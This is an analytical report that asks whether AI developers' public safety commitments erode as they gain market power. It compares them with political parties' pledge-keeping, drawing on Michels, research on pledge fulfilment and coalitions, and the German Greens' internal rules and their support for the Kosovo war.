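# Do safety commitments of AI developers erode as they gain market power?

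## What counts as erosion, and why compare companies with parties

Companies that build advanced AI often make public promises about safety, such as testing new models for dangerous abilities, publishing the results, giving outsiders some control over the company, or holding back a model they cannot make safe. Three developers became known partly for such promises: DeepMind, a London laboratory that Google bought in 2014; OpenAI, founded as a charity in 2015; and Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees in 2021. All three have since become very large businesses or parts of one. Did their promises weaken as they grew, and was growth the reason? Political scientists have worked on a similar question for more than a century. They study parties that campaign against the establishment, win office, and then have to govern under pressure from partners, creditors and their own officials.

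In early 2026 Anthropic, by then valued at $380 billion, rewrote its frontier safety policy, the published rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The new version dropped what many readers had taken for a pause commitment, a promise to stop training or releasing models when safeguards are not adequate to their capabilities. Anthropic said it made the change because holding back alone would cede ground to less responsible developers. The question of erosion needs careful terms because people can accept all these facts and still disagree about whether the company broke a promise, corrected a mistake or gave way to its rivals.

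### Commitments and the ways they weaken

A commitment is a public statement that binds a party or company to an action or limit specific enough for someone to check later whether it was kept. "We take safety seriously" is too vague to check. "We will publish our test results with every major release" counts as a commitment if the company has said what makes a release major. This definition excludes much of what companies say about themselves, including most founding rhetoric.

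Erosion is a change that leaves a commitment weaker than when it was made, through breach, revision or lapse. Suppose a developer has promised a safety report with every new model. Releasing a model without a report is a breach. Rewriting the promise first, so that reports will follow "when practicable", is a revision. If the developer had instead promised to set up a reporting scheme by June, and June passes without one, the commitment has lapsed. The public gets fewer reports in all three cases. Outsiders can detect a breach from the missing report and a revision by comparing the two texts, but a lapse may leave no trace, so they are likely to undercount it.

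Some changes to safety policies are improvements. Early policies contained guesses about technology that did not exist yet, and some of those guesses were probably wrong. To tell erosion from learning, it helps to ask whether the company published a reason for the change, whether anyone showed that the old rule did not work, and whether the new text demands less.

The question about demands determines whether there is any erosion to explain. A company that replaces a faulty test with an equally strict one has learned something without weakening its commitment. If the new text does demand less, the other two questions show how well the company can justify the change. A published reason is weak evidence by itself, because the company that wants the change also writes the reason. Evidence that the old rule failed is much stronger, for instance results showing that a danger threshold kept flagging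 harmless models. High cost alone does not show that a rule failed, because a pause commitment is working as designed even when the pause it requires is expensive. Many revisions also tighten one clause and loosen another, so they have to be read clause by clause.

Market power is a company's ability to set prices and terms without losing its customers. Outsiders usually have to infer it from market share, revenue and freedom from any single partner. These signs can conflict, as when a developer's revenue multiplies while one supplier provides nearly all its computing power. A company with many customers may also be unable to raise prices if those customers can switch quickly. Growth is therefore not the same as market power, and the main theories of how organisations drift from their promises differ on whether market power makes drift more or less likely.

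### Three theories of drift

The oldest theory comes from Robert Michels, a German-born sociologist who published his study of socialist parties and trade unions in 1911. *Oligarchy*, an English selection from that book, argues that an organization of ten thousand members has to delegate, because its members cannot meet often and no speaker could make himself heard if they did. At first the members control their delegates closely. Early Italian farm workers' leagues required a four-fifths majority to elect a chief, and a representative could not open wage talks without written authority signed by every member. Some early English unions filled posts in rotation or by lot.

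As the work gets harder, the organisation needs negotiating and legal skills that choosing officials by lot cannot guarantee, so it starts to select for skill and eventually to train for it. German socialists, for example, opened a school for party officials in Berlin in 1906. Trained officials stay in their posts because nobody else could take over at short notice, and members hesitate to dismiss them even though they are free to. Leaders learn to use this hesitation. In 1906, 24 of the 27 Italian socialist deputies resigned their seats in a quarrel with the rank and file over a general strike, and voters re-elected all but three of them. Michels summed up the argument as "Who says organization, says oligarchy."

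The rules that disappeared were the ones that constrained leaders, and often nobody had repealed them. Michels argued that members could lose control while the wording of the rules stayed the same, which is closer to lapse than to revision in the terms above. Comparing two editions of a rulebook would not detect this loss of control. His evidence has limits, though. He collected telling anecdotes, relied in places on national character, and wrote about leaders who escape their members' control rather than parties that drop their policies.

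As a student socialist, the American sociologist Seymour Martin Lipset wondered about something closer to broken promises, namely why reform movements so often furthered the opposite of their aims once they held power (Lipset 1988). He found Michels's answer the best available, but then found an organisation that did not fit it. The International Typographical Union, the North American printers' union, was large and still governed itself democratically. AcaWiki's *Union democracy*, a summary of the 1956 book that Lipset wrote with Martin Trow and James Coleman, describes two active political parties inside the union. Lipset and Trow surveyed 434 ordinary members in New York, and also questioned shop chairmen and the leaders of both parties. Lipset concluded that Michels's "iron law" was not absolute. One union is enough to refute a law, but it cannot show how common the exceptions are. It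 does suggest that an exception might require an organised opposition with a real chance of taking over. AI companies have nothing quite like that, and the nearest equivalent is probably independent directors, or outside trustees with the power to appoint them.

Another kind of drift is in an organisation's goals. A movement hires staff, rents offices and comes to rely on dues and donors. Its leaders then favour campaigns that keep money and members coming, and soften aims that would drive them away, until keeping the organisation alive becomes the main aim. Sociologists usually credit this model to Max Weber and Michels. Mayer Zald and Roberta Ash are often cited for it too, but their 1966 article tried to identify when it fails. In *Now We Are Almost Fifty!*, Garner and Zald (2012) recalled that the work grew out of an exam answer by Ash (later Garner) for a 1963 seminar, where much of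 the discussion had been about the limits of the Weber-Michels model. Zald and Ash argued that a movement organisation might decline, grow, split, merge or vanish, or become more radical or more democratic, depending on the pressures inside and outside it. On this view, a company could also tighten its commitments as it grows, depending on the pressures it is under.

The inclusion-moderation thesis, as Schwedler (2011) defined it in *Can Islamists Become Moderates?*, holds that radical groups and individuals may become more moderate once they are let into open political competition. The usual explanations are that a party competing for votes has reason to move towards the centre, where many of the votes are, and that a party sharing government has to compromise with its partners. Schwedler traced the idea from Michels through Samuel Huntington, who described a bargain in which opposition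 groups gain access to power after giving up violence and revolution. She also drew on Adam Przeworski and John Sprague's work on socialist parties and Stathis Kalyvas's on Catholic ones. Both kinds of party entered the system expecting quick gains and ended up compromising as they became enmeshed in it. Schwedler distinguished changed behaviour from changed belief, because a party may act moderately for tactical reasons and keep its old aims. Commitments are easier to assess, because an outsider can check conduct without knowing what anyone believes.

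Some of the best causal evidence comes from Danish local councils. *Reining in the Rascals* (Hjorth, Nyrup and Larsen, 2021) studied "challenger parties", meaning parties with no experience of national government. This report's term "insurgent party" is similar, but an insurgent party also campaigns against the established parties. Using data from more than 2,500 local elections, the study compared challengers that narrowly won a council seat with challengers that narrowly missed one. Chance largely decides such close results, so later differences are likely to come from holding the seat. Winning a seat raised a challenger's probability of joining the governing coalition after the next election by about 20 percentage points, while established parties gained no such advantage. In candidate surveys, challengers who held seats also took more moderate positions and used language closer to that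 of established parties. The comparison shows that holding a seat helps challengers join coalitions, but it cannot show that moderation is the reason. Hjorth and colleagues accept that established politicians may simply have got used to the newcomers.

Results from national politics are more mixed. Wagner, Schafer and Yavuz (2025), in *Opposition to Government and Back*, measured how 67 parties in eight European countries spoke about immigration in parliament. Far-right parties moderated only minimally when they entered government and became more radical again when they left. Earlier research that Wagner and colleagues review suggests this is partly because such parties often compromise on economic policy, which their conservative partners care about, and hold their position on immigration. Parties can also make concessions before taking office, as Austria's far-right Freedom Party did when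 it had to reverse its opposition to the European Union and condemn Nazism to join the government in 2000. *Populists in power*, a study of Israeli legislators' tweets from 2015 to 2022, found that coalition members generally used less populist language, but radical-right backbenchers showed no such change.

The need for partners may explain part of this spread. In *Do European left-wing populists in government become more moderate?*, Thomeczek found at least some moderation in three left-wing parties: Syriza in Greece, Podemos in Spain and Die Linke in the German states. Podemos governed as a junior partner, and Syriza governed a country that depended on loans. Fidesz in Hungary and Law and Justice in Poland had absolute majorities for years and radicalised. These are only a few cases, and Thomeczek notes that parties in coalitions, such as the Freedom Party and Italy's Lega, have not moderated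 in the long run either. Still, depending on others seems to explain compromise better than holding office alone. Most of this research measures tone and policy positions rather than whether parties keep their pledges, and a party can soften its tone while keeping every pledge, or break pledges without softening its tone.

### From parties to companies

Three pressures carry over from parties to companies, with varying strain.

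| Pressure | On a party in government | On an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Coalition pressure: the need to give up promises to keep partners whose support one cannot do without | Coalition partners whose votes keep the government in office | Cloud providers that supply computing power; governments that buy or regulate AI systems |
| Funding pressure: the need to satisfy those who supply money or other scarce resources | Creditors and lenders | Investors, and cloud providers when they also invest |
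| Administrative pressure: the pull of running a large organisation | Ministries, with their routines and specialists | Large product organisations, with release dates, sales targets and specialists |

Cloud providers appear twice in the mapping, as coalition partners and as creditors, which is a weakness. In politics, the partner who can bring down a government and the creditor who can cut off its money are usually different people with different demands. A single technology company can hold both positions towards an AI developer, which makes it hard to say which pressure produced a given concession. A coalition partner also wants to advance a published programme, so observers can often see what it asked for and what it got, whereas a cloud provider mostly wants revenue, and much of what it agrees with a developer is confidential.

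The largest difference is that companies face no elections. A party that drops a promise must face voters again within a few years, and its rivals have good reason to remind voters of the dropped promise. Customers can leave an AI company at any time, but they are buying a product, and few are likely to cancel a subscription because the company changed its rules on testing for biological weapons.

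Companies also write their own promises and mostly judge for themselves whether they have kept them. Parties write their own manifestos too, but opponents, journalists and scholars can usually see whether a tax went up. Checking whether a company has followed its frontier safety policy may require test results on a model that nobody outside the company has used. A company can also rewrite its policy at any time, whereas a manifesto stays on record as what voters were offered. We should therefore expect companies to revise their promises more often than parties do and to break them outright less often, so counting only outright breaches would understate how much company commitments erode.

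There are also far fewer cases here than in the Danish study, which had thousands of elections. This report covers three developers and the pledges companies have made jointly. The three were picked because they made prominent promises and grew very large. A developer that stayed small because it kept its promise would not be among them, so the sample may overstate how often commitments give way. With so few cases, one can show that a mechanism operated in a particular company but can't estimate how often it operates.

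Nobody appears to have tested the comparison directly, for example by scoring party pledges and AI companies' commitments on the same scale. A dispute in research on parties suggests how such a test could go wrong. Kalyvas compared Belgium's Catholic party of the 1880s with an Algerian Islamist party of the early 1990s. He argued that the Catholics could make believable promises of moderation because their church had a central authority, which Islam lacks. Schwedler objected that he had compared the institutions of one church with a whole religion. Comparing "the AI industry" with a single party would repeat the error. The fair comparison is between one company and one party, looking in each at the people who had the power to keep or drop a particular promise.

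### Five expectations and a rival

The theories lead to five expectations about AI developers, some much better founded than others.

1. Sharing power costs promises. A developer that needs a partner's computing power or a government's goodwill should weaken the commitments that partner dislikes. The change may come before the deal, as the Freedom Party's reversals did, so looking only at what happened afterwards would miss some of it.

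2. Promises that are costly to financiers go first. Publishing a report is cheap. Delaying a profitable model or capping investors' returns is not, and those promises should be the earliest to weaken when a company needs money. An expensive commitment that came through a large funding round intact would count against this.

3. Leaders shed rules that bind them. This is Michels's mechanism, and it needs no outside pressure. It applies to boards that can dismiss a chief executive, to outside trustees and to ethics committees. Formal abolition is only the visible form. A committee that stops meeting, or a seat that stays empty, would fit Michels at least as well.

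4. Newcomers grow like established actors. The safety policies of young developers and older technology companies should become more alike, as Danish challengers came to resemble their established colleagues. It matters who moved, however. Wagner and colleagues found that mainstream conservative parties shifted towards the far right on immigration, and big technology companies might likewise copy a newcomer's safety rules.

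5. Promises to refrain last longer than promises to act. A company can keep a promise not to build something by doing nothing. A promise to publish or to set up a body needs staff, money and somebody who remembers the deadline, all of which administrative pressure wears down. This is the shakiest of the five. A promise not to sell something gets more expensive as the market for it grows, and a pause commitment, which is a promise to refrain, may be the most expensive of all.

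These expectations imply different effects of market power. If partners and financiers cause the erosion, market power should protect commitments, because a powerful company can refuse them. If Michels is right, market power should worsen erosion, because success makes leaders look indispensable, and a company that no longer needs any single partner has also lost an outsider who could have held it to its commitments.

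The rival view is that safety commitments erode mainly because of competition, when companies lack market power. If one of two evenly matched developers delays a model for safety reasons, customers go to the other, investors and computing suppliers may follow, and the careful developer has less money for its next model, including for making it safe. On this view, a developer with a secure lead could keep its promises without losing much business. Anthropic gave a reason of this kind for its 2026 revision. Some policies reflect the same argument in a competitor clause, which lets a company relax its safeguards when rivals proceed without comparable ones.

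A company that wanted to loosen its rules for other reasons would also have an incentive to blame competition. Timing helps only somewhat to separate market power from competition as explanations, because the leading developers' revenues rose during the same years in which they were racing one another. A commitment that weakened just after a jump in revenue fits either explanation. A company that loosened its rules while comfortably ahead would be much harder to explain by competition, and so would one that kept an expensive promise while competitors were overtaking it.

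## How often parties keep their promises in government

Political parties offer a way to test whether power makes promises more or less likely to be kept, because governments differ in how much they have to share power. Some parties govern alone, some lead coalitions and some join as junior partners, and a few years later anyone can check which promises they kept. In 31 of the 33 countries in one international survey, more people disagreed than agreed that the politicians they elect try to keep their campaign promises.

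The Comparative Pledges Project is a network of political scientists who list the promises in election manifestos and compare each one with what the government went on to do. The project's first major article, *The Fulfillment of Parties' Election Pledges* (Thomson, Royed and colleagues, 2017), covers more than 20,000 pledges from 57 election campaigns in twelve countries. An earlier manuscript of the article covers 18,743 pledges from 54 campaigns and gives the detailed figures.

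### What counts as a kept promise

These researchers define a pledge as a statement that commits a party to one specific action or outcome, so that someone can later determine whether it happened. Soft wording such as "we support" is enough if the support is unequivocal. They treat "we will ensure that our government shows respect for families" as rhetoric despite its firm tone, because no evidence could settle whether it came true. This report uses a very similar definition of a commitment for companies. Many of the failures the researchers record are lapses, in which the government's term ends without the promised action or outcome.

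Identifying a party's promises is harder than judging whether it kept them. Nine researchers independently read part of the Canadian Conservatives' 2008 manifesto and between them marked 99 statements as pledges. On average, any two of them agreed on 74% of the 99. This measure is strict, because statements that neither member of a pair had marked still lowered the pair's score. Tests within single countries produced agreement of 80% to 94%. Still, trained readers disagreed about a fair number of promises in a document written for the general public.

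In the second step, country specialists consulted laws, ministerial decrees, budgets and statistics, and classed each pledge as fully, partially or not fulfilled. When seven researchers classified the same 40 pledges, pairs of them agreed 93% of the time. But all seven used evidence that each country's specialist had already collected, so the test doesn't show whether a different specialist would have found the same evidence.

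The main analyses combine full and partial fulfilment because the Italian and Spanish studies did not separate them. A party that promised to cut a tax rate from 25% to 20% but only got it down to 23% therefore counts as having kept its pledge. This raises the overall rates and may also hide some of how much sharing power reduces fulfilment, since a compromise that delivers half a promise counts the same as full delivery. Thomson and colleagues also ran the analysis with full, partial and no fulfilment as separate categories, and their main findings held.

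### Most promises kept, with some discounts

In the manuscript, parties that entered government at least partly kept 5,044 of their 8,547 pledges, or 59%. The published article's summary also reports that they kept a clear majority, with rates well above 80% in some cases. *Promises made, promises kept?* (Schneider and Thomson 2026), a later book using the project's data, puts the overall share at 61%. The popular view that parties habitually break their promises looks wrong, at least for the twelve democracies studied.

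Parties don't deserve credit for all of the 59%, because some pledges come true whoever wins. In Germany, 45% of the opposition parties' pledges were at least partly fulfilled, some because the governing parties had promised the same thing or because the policy was uncontroversial. The governing parties also made 755 pledges to leave something as it was. They kept 89% of these, with little difference between types of government. Without these pledges, the overall rate drops to about 56%.

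The 89% figure fits the expectation that promises to refrain last longer than promises to act, but it is weak evidence about pause commitments. A government can leave the existing law in force by doing nothing, whereas a developer has to stop its usual work of releasing models in order to pause.

Parties new to office were less likely to keep a pledge than parties already in government when they made it. Newcomers' odds of keeping a pledge (the chance of keeping it divided by the chance of not keeping it) were about half those of incumbents, with ratios of 0.54 and 0.50 in the two main models. If an incumbent had a 60% chance of keeping a promise, a newcomer in otherwise similar circumstances would have had about a 44% chance. Opposition parties that had governed before did not differ reliably from incumbents.

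The newcomers' disadvantage was greatest when they governed alone and had no coalition partner to blame. The ratio was 0.32 for parties governing alone and 0.69 for those in coalitions, though the coalition result could have been due to chance. The exact size of the 0.32 estimate is unreliable because the model included only 31 manifestos, and newcomers wrote only some of them.

This does not necessarily show erosion. Thomson and colleagues suggest that a party which does not expect to govern may make promises that are hard to keep, in which case the problem existed before the party took office. Inexperience and disorganisation could also lower fulfilment. Austria has one of the lowest fulfilment rates of the twelve countries, and two of its coalitions in the data included the far-right Freedom Party, which had little experience of national government and kept quarrelling internally until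 the first of the two cabinets fell early. The same ambiguity will come up with AI developers, some of which made their most sweeping promises when they were small and had nothing to sell.

### Pressure from the world economy

People and events outside a government can also limit what it can do. Schneider and Thomson (2023), in *Globalization and Promissory Representation*, argued that pledge research had focused on domestic power-sharing and overlooked the world economy. They proposed that exposure to the world economy could lead to broken promises in three ways. Treaties may forbid what a party promised, internationally mobile firms and investors may resist it, and an economic shock may make it unaffordable.

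In their 2026 book, they test the idea on 7,770 promises from 81 manifestos, all by parties that went on to govern. They measure exposure with an index of trade and financial flows and the rules governing them. The United States of the 1970s, for example, was relatively insulated, while Ireland around 2000 was highly exposed. An increase of one standard deviation (a common measure of how widely countries are spread around the average) in the index goes with a 38% fall in the odds that a party keeps a promise. The model's predicted chance of fulfilment is 81% in a country two standard deviations below average exposure and 50% in a country one standard deviation above it.

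These are still correlations, although the model controls for economic growth, the type of government and fixed differences between countries. Promise-keeping did not visibly decline during the decades when these economies opened up. The effect appears only after the model adjusts for everything else that was changing, so our confidence in it should depend on how well we think the model does that.

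Exposure reduced promise-keeping among left-wing parties but had no clear effect on the more right-wing ones, which wrote 44 of the 81 manifestos. Left-wing parties more often promise regulation and public spending, which firms and investors tend to dislike. Actual flows of money and goods mattered more than the legal rules on trade, and a separate measure of economic uncertainty had no detectable effect. These results suggest that much of the pressure comes from market actors and affects the promises they object to. They give decent support to the expectation that governments drop promises costly to financiers first, and Syriza's confrontation with Greece's creditors is an extreme case of this.

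Right-wing parties also fail to keep some promises. Before the 2010 election, the British Conservatives promised to cut net migration to below 100,000 a year. Schneider and Thomson concluded that the government seriously tried to do so but failed, partly because European Union law guaranteed free movement to EU citizens and partly because of business interests and economic conditions.

Parties in exposed countries do not respond to this by promising less. Across 178 manifestos from eleven countries, the number of promises was unrelated to economic exposure, and parties in more exposed countries devoted a slightly larger share of their promises to expanding public programmes. Schneider and Thomson give two reasons. Party officials often cannot foresee which promises will run into trouble, and even when they can, an ambitious promise wins votes now while the punishment for breaking it comes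 later, if at all. A start-up that recruits staff or raises money on its reputation for safety has a similar incentive to promise more than it can be sure of delivering.

An Australian example resembles the way companies rewrite safety policies. Before the May 2022 election, the Labor Party promised to keep a set of tax cuts that its opponents had already passed into law, including one mainly for higher earners due in July 2024. In January 2024, with living costs rising, the Labor government roughly halved the cut for higher earners and gave the money to people on lower and middle incomes. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the after-effects of the pandemic and the war in Ukraine had been worse than anyone anticipated, though both had begun before the election.

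The government had promised to keep the old plan, and nobody had shown that it would fail to serve its purpose, though many voters probably preferred the new one. The government had more than a bare excuse, because circumstances had changed and it had published a reason for switching, but neither was evidence that the original commitment was mistaken.

### What a seat on the council changes

A weakness of all these comparisons is that parties with more power differ from parties with less in many other ways. The Danish council study avoids this problem by comparing parties just above and just below the cut-off for winning a seat. The method is called regression discontinuity because it tests for a sudden jump in parties' later fortunes at the cut-off.

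Danish parties can pool their votes in electoral alliances, and the number of votes a party needs for its first seat depends on how the other parties did, so the cut-off varies. Hjorth and colleagues calculated how many votes each party without a seat had been from winning one, and how many votes each party with a single seat had been from losing it. They then estimated the chance of joining the governing coalition after the *next* election, separately for parties just above and just below the cut-off, and treated the difference at the cut-off as the effect of holding a seat. They counted a party as having joined if it got the chair of a council committee, a paid post with some executive power. They found no sign that parties bunched just above the cut-off, which would have suggested that some could engineer a narrow win.

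The 2021 version rounds the effect to 20 percentage points, but its main estimate is 17, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2 to 33, so the effect could be very large or almost nothing. This estimate compares 106 narrow winners with 126 narrow losers, all from either the right-wing populist Danish People's Party or the far-left Red-Green Alliance. The "more than 2,500 elections" in the study's description are the whole data set, which goes back to 1971.

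Other results make the finding more believable. Near the cut-off, challengers without a seat had almost no chance of joining the next coalition, while established parties without one had a chance of roughly 20%. This difference disappeared among parties that had held a seat. The effect also roughly doubled, to about 35 percentage points, after the researchers excluded councils where one party had a majority and needed no partners. *How Do Challenger Parties Gain Access to Government?* (Hjorth, Larsen and Nyrup) reports a similar result from a rougher comparison of 19 Western European countries between 1950 and 2017, where a challenger's chance of entering national government about doubled after one term in parliament.

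The study gives fairly good evidence that holding a seat helps parties gain power, but weaker evidence that it also changes what they stand for. The weaker evidence comes from questionnaires that candidates filled in for a voting-advice website before the 2013 and 2017 elections. Those two elections had too few close results to repeat the cut-off comparison, so the researchers had to compare all challengers who held seats with all those who did not.

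The seat-holders' positions were closer to the local average, by about a fifth of the full range across all parties. Software trained to distinguish challengers from established parties by their wording misclassified about 15% of the seat-holders as established politicians, compared with 10% of the others. But a radical party may win seats where its local candidates were already moderate. The published version of *Reigning in the Rascals* (Hjorth, Nyrup and Larsen, 2025) describes these results as "consistent with a moderation mechanism", and the evidence doesn't support a much stronger claim.

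If the moderation is real, these challengers would have moved towards the centre before anyone shared power with them, since they had seats on the council but mostly no part in running it. That would fit the expectation that promises can weaken before a deal is made.

### Radical parties that stayed radical

In national politics, the Danish People's Party behaved differently from the other party in the Danish study. It repeatedly kept governments in office by supporting them from outside the cabinet, and used that position to reshape Danish immigration law. Akkerman, de Lange and Rooduijn (2016), in *Avoiding the mainstream*, argue that radical-right parties in office become more mainstream mostly in their conduct. Their programmes are soon as radical as ever once they return to opposition.

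They manage this partly by accepting their partners' economic reforms in exchange for concessions on immigration. They can also leave disputed issues out of their agreements with governing parties. Akkerman and colleagues describe how the Danish People's Party and Geert Wilders's Freedom Party in the Netherlands did this with Islam, which left them free to keep campaigning against it.

Trading may also explain why Thomson and colleagues, surprisingly, found no evidence in the pledge data that parties in ideologically diverse coalitions keep fewer promises. They point out that ideologically distant parties often make promises about different subjects, so each can get its way on its own subjects. Controlling the ministry responsible for a promise did not help a party keep it, but the odds of fulfilment nearly doubled if another coalition party had made a similar promise. Coalition partners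 seem to settle most of these questions between them, whichever party runs the ministry.

Counting kept promises can mislead when parties trade some promises for others, because a count gives each one the same weight. A party that gives up ten minor pledges to secure the one its voters care about will look less reliable than a party that does the reverse. A score of AI companies' commitments would have the same problem if it gave publishing a report as much weight as delaying a dangerous model.

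Voters do not seem to see much moderation either. *Public perceptions of populist radical parties in government* (Marini, 2026) used data from 29 elections in 20 European countries and found no conclusive evidence that people regard populist radical parties in government as more moderate than similar parties outside it. The study measures reputation, which can lag behind conduct or differ from it, and Marini notes that such parties may benefit from looking uncompromising in office. *Less populist in power* compared four populist parties' Facebook posts in opposition and in government and found no common trend. The Israeli study of legislators' tweets had similarly mixed results.

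These results are evidence against the idea that holding office automatically moderates parties new to government. They are weaker evidence about promises, since most of them concern positions, tone or image. They do suggest that parties choose where to compromise, and that a commitment central to a party's identity can survive in office when the party has something else to trade.

### Governing alone

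The clearest pattern in the pledge data is that parties keep more of their promises when they govern alone than when they share power. In Britain, five consecutive single-party majority governments at least partly kept 494 of their 575 pledges, or 86%. In Sweden, the Social Democrats governed alone without a majority and kept 112 of 129 pledges, or 87%. The four-party centre-right coalition that replaced them in 2006 had a majority but kept 92 of 135, or 68%.

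Thomson and colleagues found the same pattern in wider data. After allowing for economic growth, the length of the government's term and other influences, parties in majority coalitions had 66% lower odds of keeping a pledge than parties governing alone with a majority. (The manuscript's text gives 76%, but its odds ratio of 0.34 implies 66%.) A pledge with an 80% chance of being kept under a single-party majority government would therefore have about a 58% chance under a majority coalition. Minority coalitions did about as badly.

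In the model restricted to coalitions, the prime minister's party had 59% higher odds of keeping a promise than its partners. Junior partners had the lowest predicted rates, and the German Greens were a junior partner.

Parties governing alone kept their promises just as often without a majority in parliament as with one. One Canadian Liberal minority government lasted little more than a year, from 2004 to 2006, and still kept 72% of its pledges. Outside the United States, the parties in these minority governments were always the largest in parliament and held 45% of the seats on average. Most were also in the political centre, which made it hard for their opponents to combine against them. They needed other parties' votes, which some, including the Swedish Social Democrats, secured through standing agreements, but they did not have to share the cabinet. It seems that a party can depend on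 others to some extent and still keep its promises, as long as it continues to set the programme.

The gap between single-party and coalition governments could simply reflect differences between countries. Single-party governments are concentrated in a few places, such as Britain, Canada and Spain, which may be better at carrying out promises for other reasons. When Thomson and colleagues compared governments only within the same country, coalitions still kept fewer promises in their simpler model, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once they also accounted for which party held the prime minister's post. That may be because few countries in the data switched between the two types of government, or because much of the advantage of governing alone comes from always holding that post. Under either explanation, parties with more control keep more of their promises.

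Parties that expect to govern alone are also unlikely to be making easier promises. Small parties that could only hope to join a coalition do not write more modest manifestos than large ones. If they did, their promises would be easier to keep, and the measured gap would understate the real one.

*Do regional governments fulfill fewer election promises than national governments?* finds that parties in Quebec keep a smaller share of their pledges than federal Canadian parties, partly because the province has to share powers and money with the federal government.

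Parties that govern alone tend to keep more of their promises than parties that share power. This counts against the view that success by itself makes leaders careless about their promises, and suggests that dependence on others causes much of the promise-breaking. If companies worked like parties, market power should protect their safety commitments.

A party governing alone has both the means to keep its promises and a strong reason to, because voters know exactly whom to blame if it doesn't. Market power would give an AI developer the means, but it is much less clear whether anything would give it a strong reason, since nobody can vote it out.

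## The German Greens in coalition

The German Greens have governed nationally twice, from 1998 to 2005 with the Social Democrats (SPD) and from 2021 to 2025 with the SPD and the liberal Free Democrats (FDP). Both times they were a junior partner, and junior partners tend to keep the fewest pledges. The Greens are a useful case because their founders distrusted leaders and wrote rules to limit their power. We can therefore follow two sets of promises, one about what the party would do in office and one about how it would control the people it sent there.

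### Rules to keep leaders weak

Activists from the environmental, anti-nuclear and peace movements founded the Greens in 1980. They called it an "anti-party party", and Weichold lists the rules that went with this label. Rotation required members of parliament to hand their seats to successors halfway through the term. The separation of office and mandate barred anyone from holding both a party post and a parliamentary seat. The imperative mandate required deputies to follow party members' instructions, but this was hard to enforce because the German constitution makes deputies answerable only to their conscience. Quotas divided posts between women and men.

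The Greens first abandoned rotation, the rule that deputies give up their seats partway through a term. The party entered the federal parliament in 1983, and most of its deputies gave up their seats in 1985, but Petra Kelly, the best known of them, refused. The rule removed people at about the time they had learned the job. The party first extended the interval to a full term, then abolished rotation in 1991, shortly after the West German Greens had lost all their seats. Electoral defeat therefore led to the first big loosening, seven years before the party entered national government.

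The defeat also helped settle a long dispute between fundamentalists and realists. Poguntke (2002) explains in *Green Parties in National Governments* that many fundamentalists thought governments lacked the power to stop pollution or the arms race, so joining one would mainly lend it respectability. The realists wanted to govern with the SPD and win whatever concessions they could. Their leading figure, Joschka Fischer, became the first Green minister in the state of Hesse in 1985, but that coalition collapsed little more than a year later in a quarrel over a plutonium plant. After 1990 many prominent fundamentalists left the party, and the realists increasingly determined its direction.

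The separation of office and mandate lasted much longer. Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung's *Bündnis 90/Die Grünen 1993 bis 2014* (2008), a list of congress decisions, traces the rule almost year by year. In 1994 delegates extended it to bar members of governments, as well as members of parliament, from party posts. In October 1998 the congress that approved the first federal coalition agreement also allowed federal ministers to keep their seats in parliament. Two months later the party cut its executive from nine members to five and created a party council exempt from the rule.

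Administrative pressure explains these changes fairly well. Poguntke found that nearly all the Green parties that entered national governments in the 1990s centralised their leadership, because they suddenly had much less time to react to events. The German party restructured itself twice soon after taking office. Ministers also had staff, media attention and a place in coalition talks, which strengthened them against ordinary members without any change in the rules.

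The party's leaders then tried to exempt the executive from the rule as well, which required a two-thirds majority at a congress. They fell 60 votes short in March 2000 and 20 short in October 2002. In December 2002 they fell eight short, according to the German broadcaster DW's *Greens to Vote on Party Change* (2003). The Irish Times' *German Greens in disarray as joint leaders have to resign* reported that Claudia Roth and Fritz Kuhn, who had just led the party to its best national result, had to give up the leadership because they had won seats in parliament.

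Their successors proposed a milder version that let a third of the executive hold seats. They put it to a ballot of all members, where it needed only a simple majority, and it passed. In 2018 a congress added an eight-month transition period, which allowed Robert Habeck to become co-leader while still a minister in Schleswig-Holstein.

The latest change came when the party was back in opposition. In March 2026 the executive and the party council called a ballot on a package of reforms titled *Erneuerung, die uns stärker macht* ("renewal that makes us stronger"; Bündnis 90/Die Grünen, 2026). On a turnout of 35%, 72% of voters agreed to let half of the executive hold parliamentary seats, according to Bündnis 90/Die Grünen's *Abstimmungsergebnisse* (2026). No more than two of the executive's six members may sit in the federal parliament, and ministers still may not join the executive. The package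 also made it harder for ordinary members to put a motion to the congress, by raising the number of supporters they need from 50 to about 90. But it also created a council of 30 to 60 members, which can submit its own motions. Its members are drawn by lot, a method Michels thought organisations abandon as they grow.

Other founding rules have survived for more than four decades. Bündnis 90/Die Grünen's *Anpassungen in der Satzung nach der Urabstimmung* (2026) shows the old and new statutes side by side. Both require two co-leaders, at least one of them a woman, and an executive that is at least half women. Federal deputies and ministers must still pay the party 15% to 20% of their income from the post. These rules burden leaders, but they do not take away a leader's seat or experience.

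The party revised its formal rules openly and by vote, and members blocked several of the revisions for years. That is a better record than Michels would have predicted. But the rule did not prevent power from concentrating. Fischer dominated the party for about a decade before he ran for any party post. Reinhard Bütikofer, one of the leaders who proposed the 2003 compromise, told DW that "curtailing power has never really worked".

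Members' views may also shift as a party settles into office. *Green Party Members and Grassroots Democracy* (Rüdig and Sajuria, 2017) used a survey of Green party members in 15 countries from 2002 and 2003. The questions on grassroots democracy covered single leaders, term limits, combining party and public office, and handing over part of one's salary. Support for grassroots democracy was weaker in parties that were established in parliament and government. It was stronger among members currently active in social movements, while past activity mattered less. A single survey cannot show that governing changed members' views, since established parties may attract different members.

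### Kosovo

The Greens' 1998 manifesto opposed "military peace enforcement and combat missions" (Jachnow's translation, in *What's Become of the German Greens*). The party won 6.7% of the vote that September. Within weeks it signed a coalition agreement with the SPD that put NATO at the centre of foreign policy, and Fischer became foreign minister. In March 1999, without authorisation from the UN Security Council, NATO began bombing Yugoslavia to stop the persecution of Kosovo Albanians. German aircraft took part in the bombing, the country's first combat mission since 1945, and the Greens stayed in the government.

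At a special congress in Bielefeld in May, opponents of the war demanded an immediate and unconditional end to the bombing. Fischer, whom a protester had hit with a bag of paint, told the delegates that he would not carry out such a decision. They voted 444 to 318 for the leadership's motion for a temporary pause to allow negotiations, but NATO kept bombing until June.

The Greens breached their manifesto, which ruled out combat missions, by supporting one in government within six months of the election. The coalition agreement had already weakened the commitment, but it did not change what the Greens had promised their voters. Party members consented afterwards, in the Bielefeld vote.

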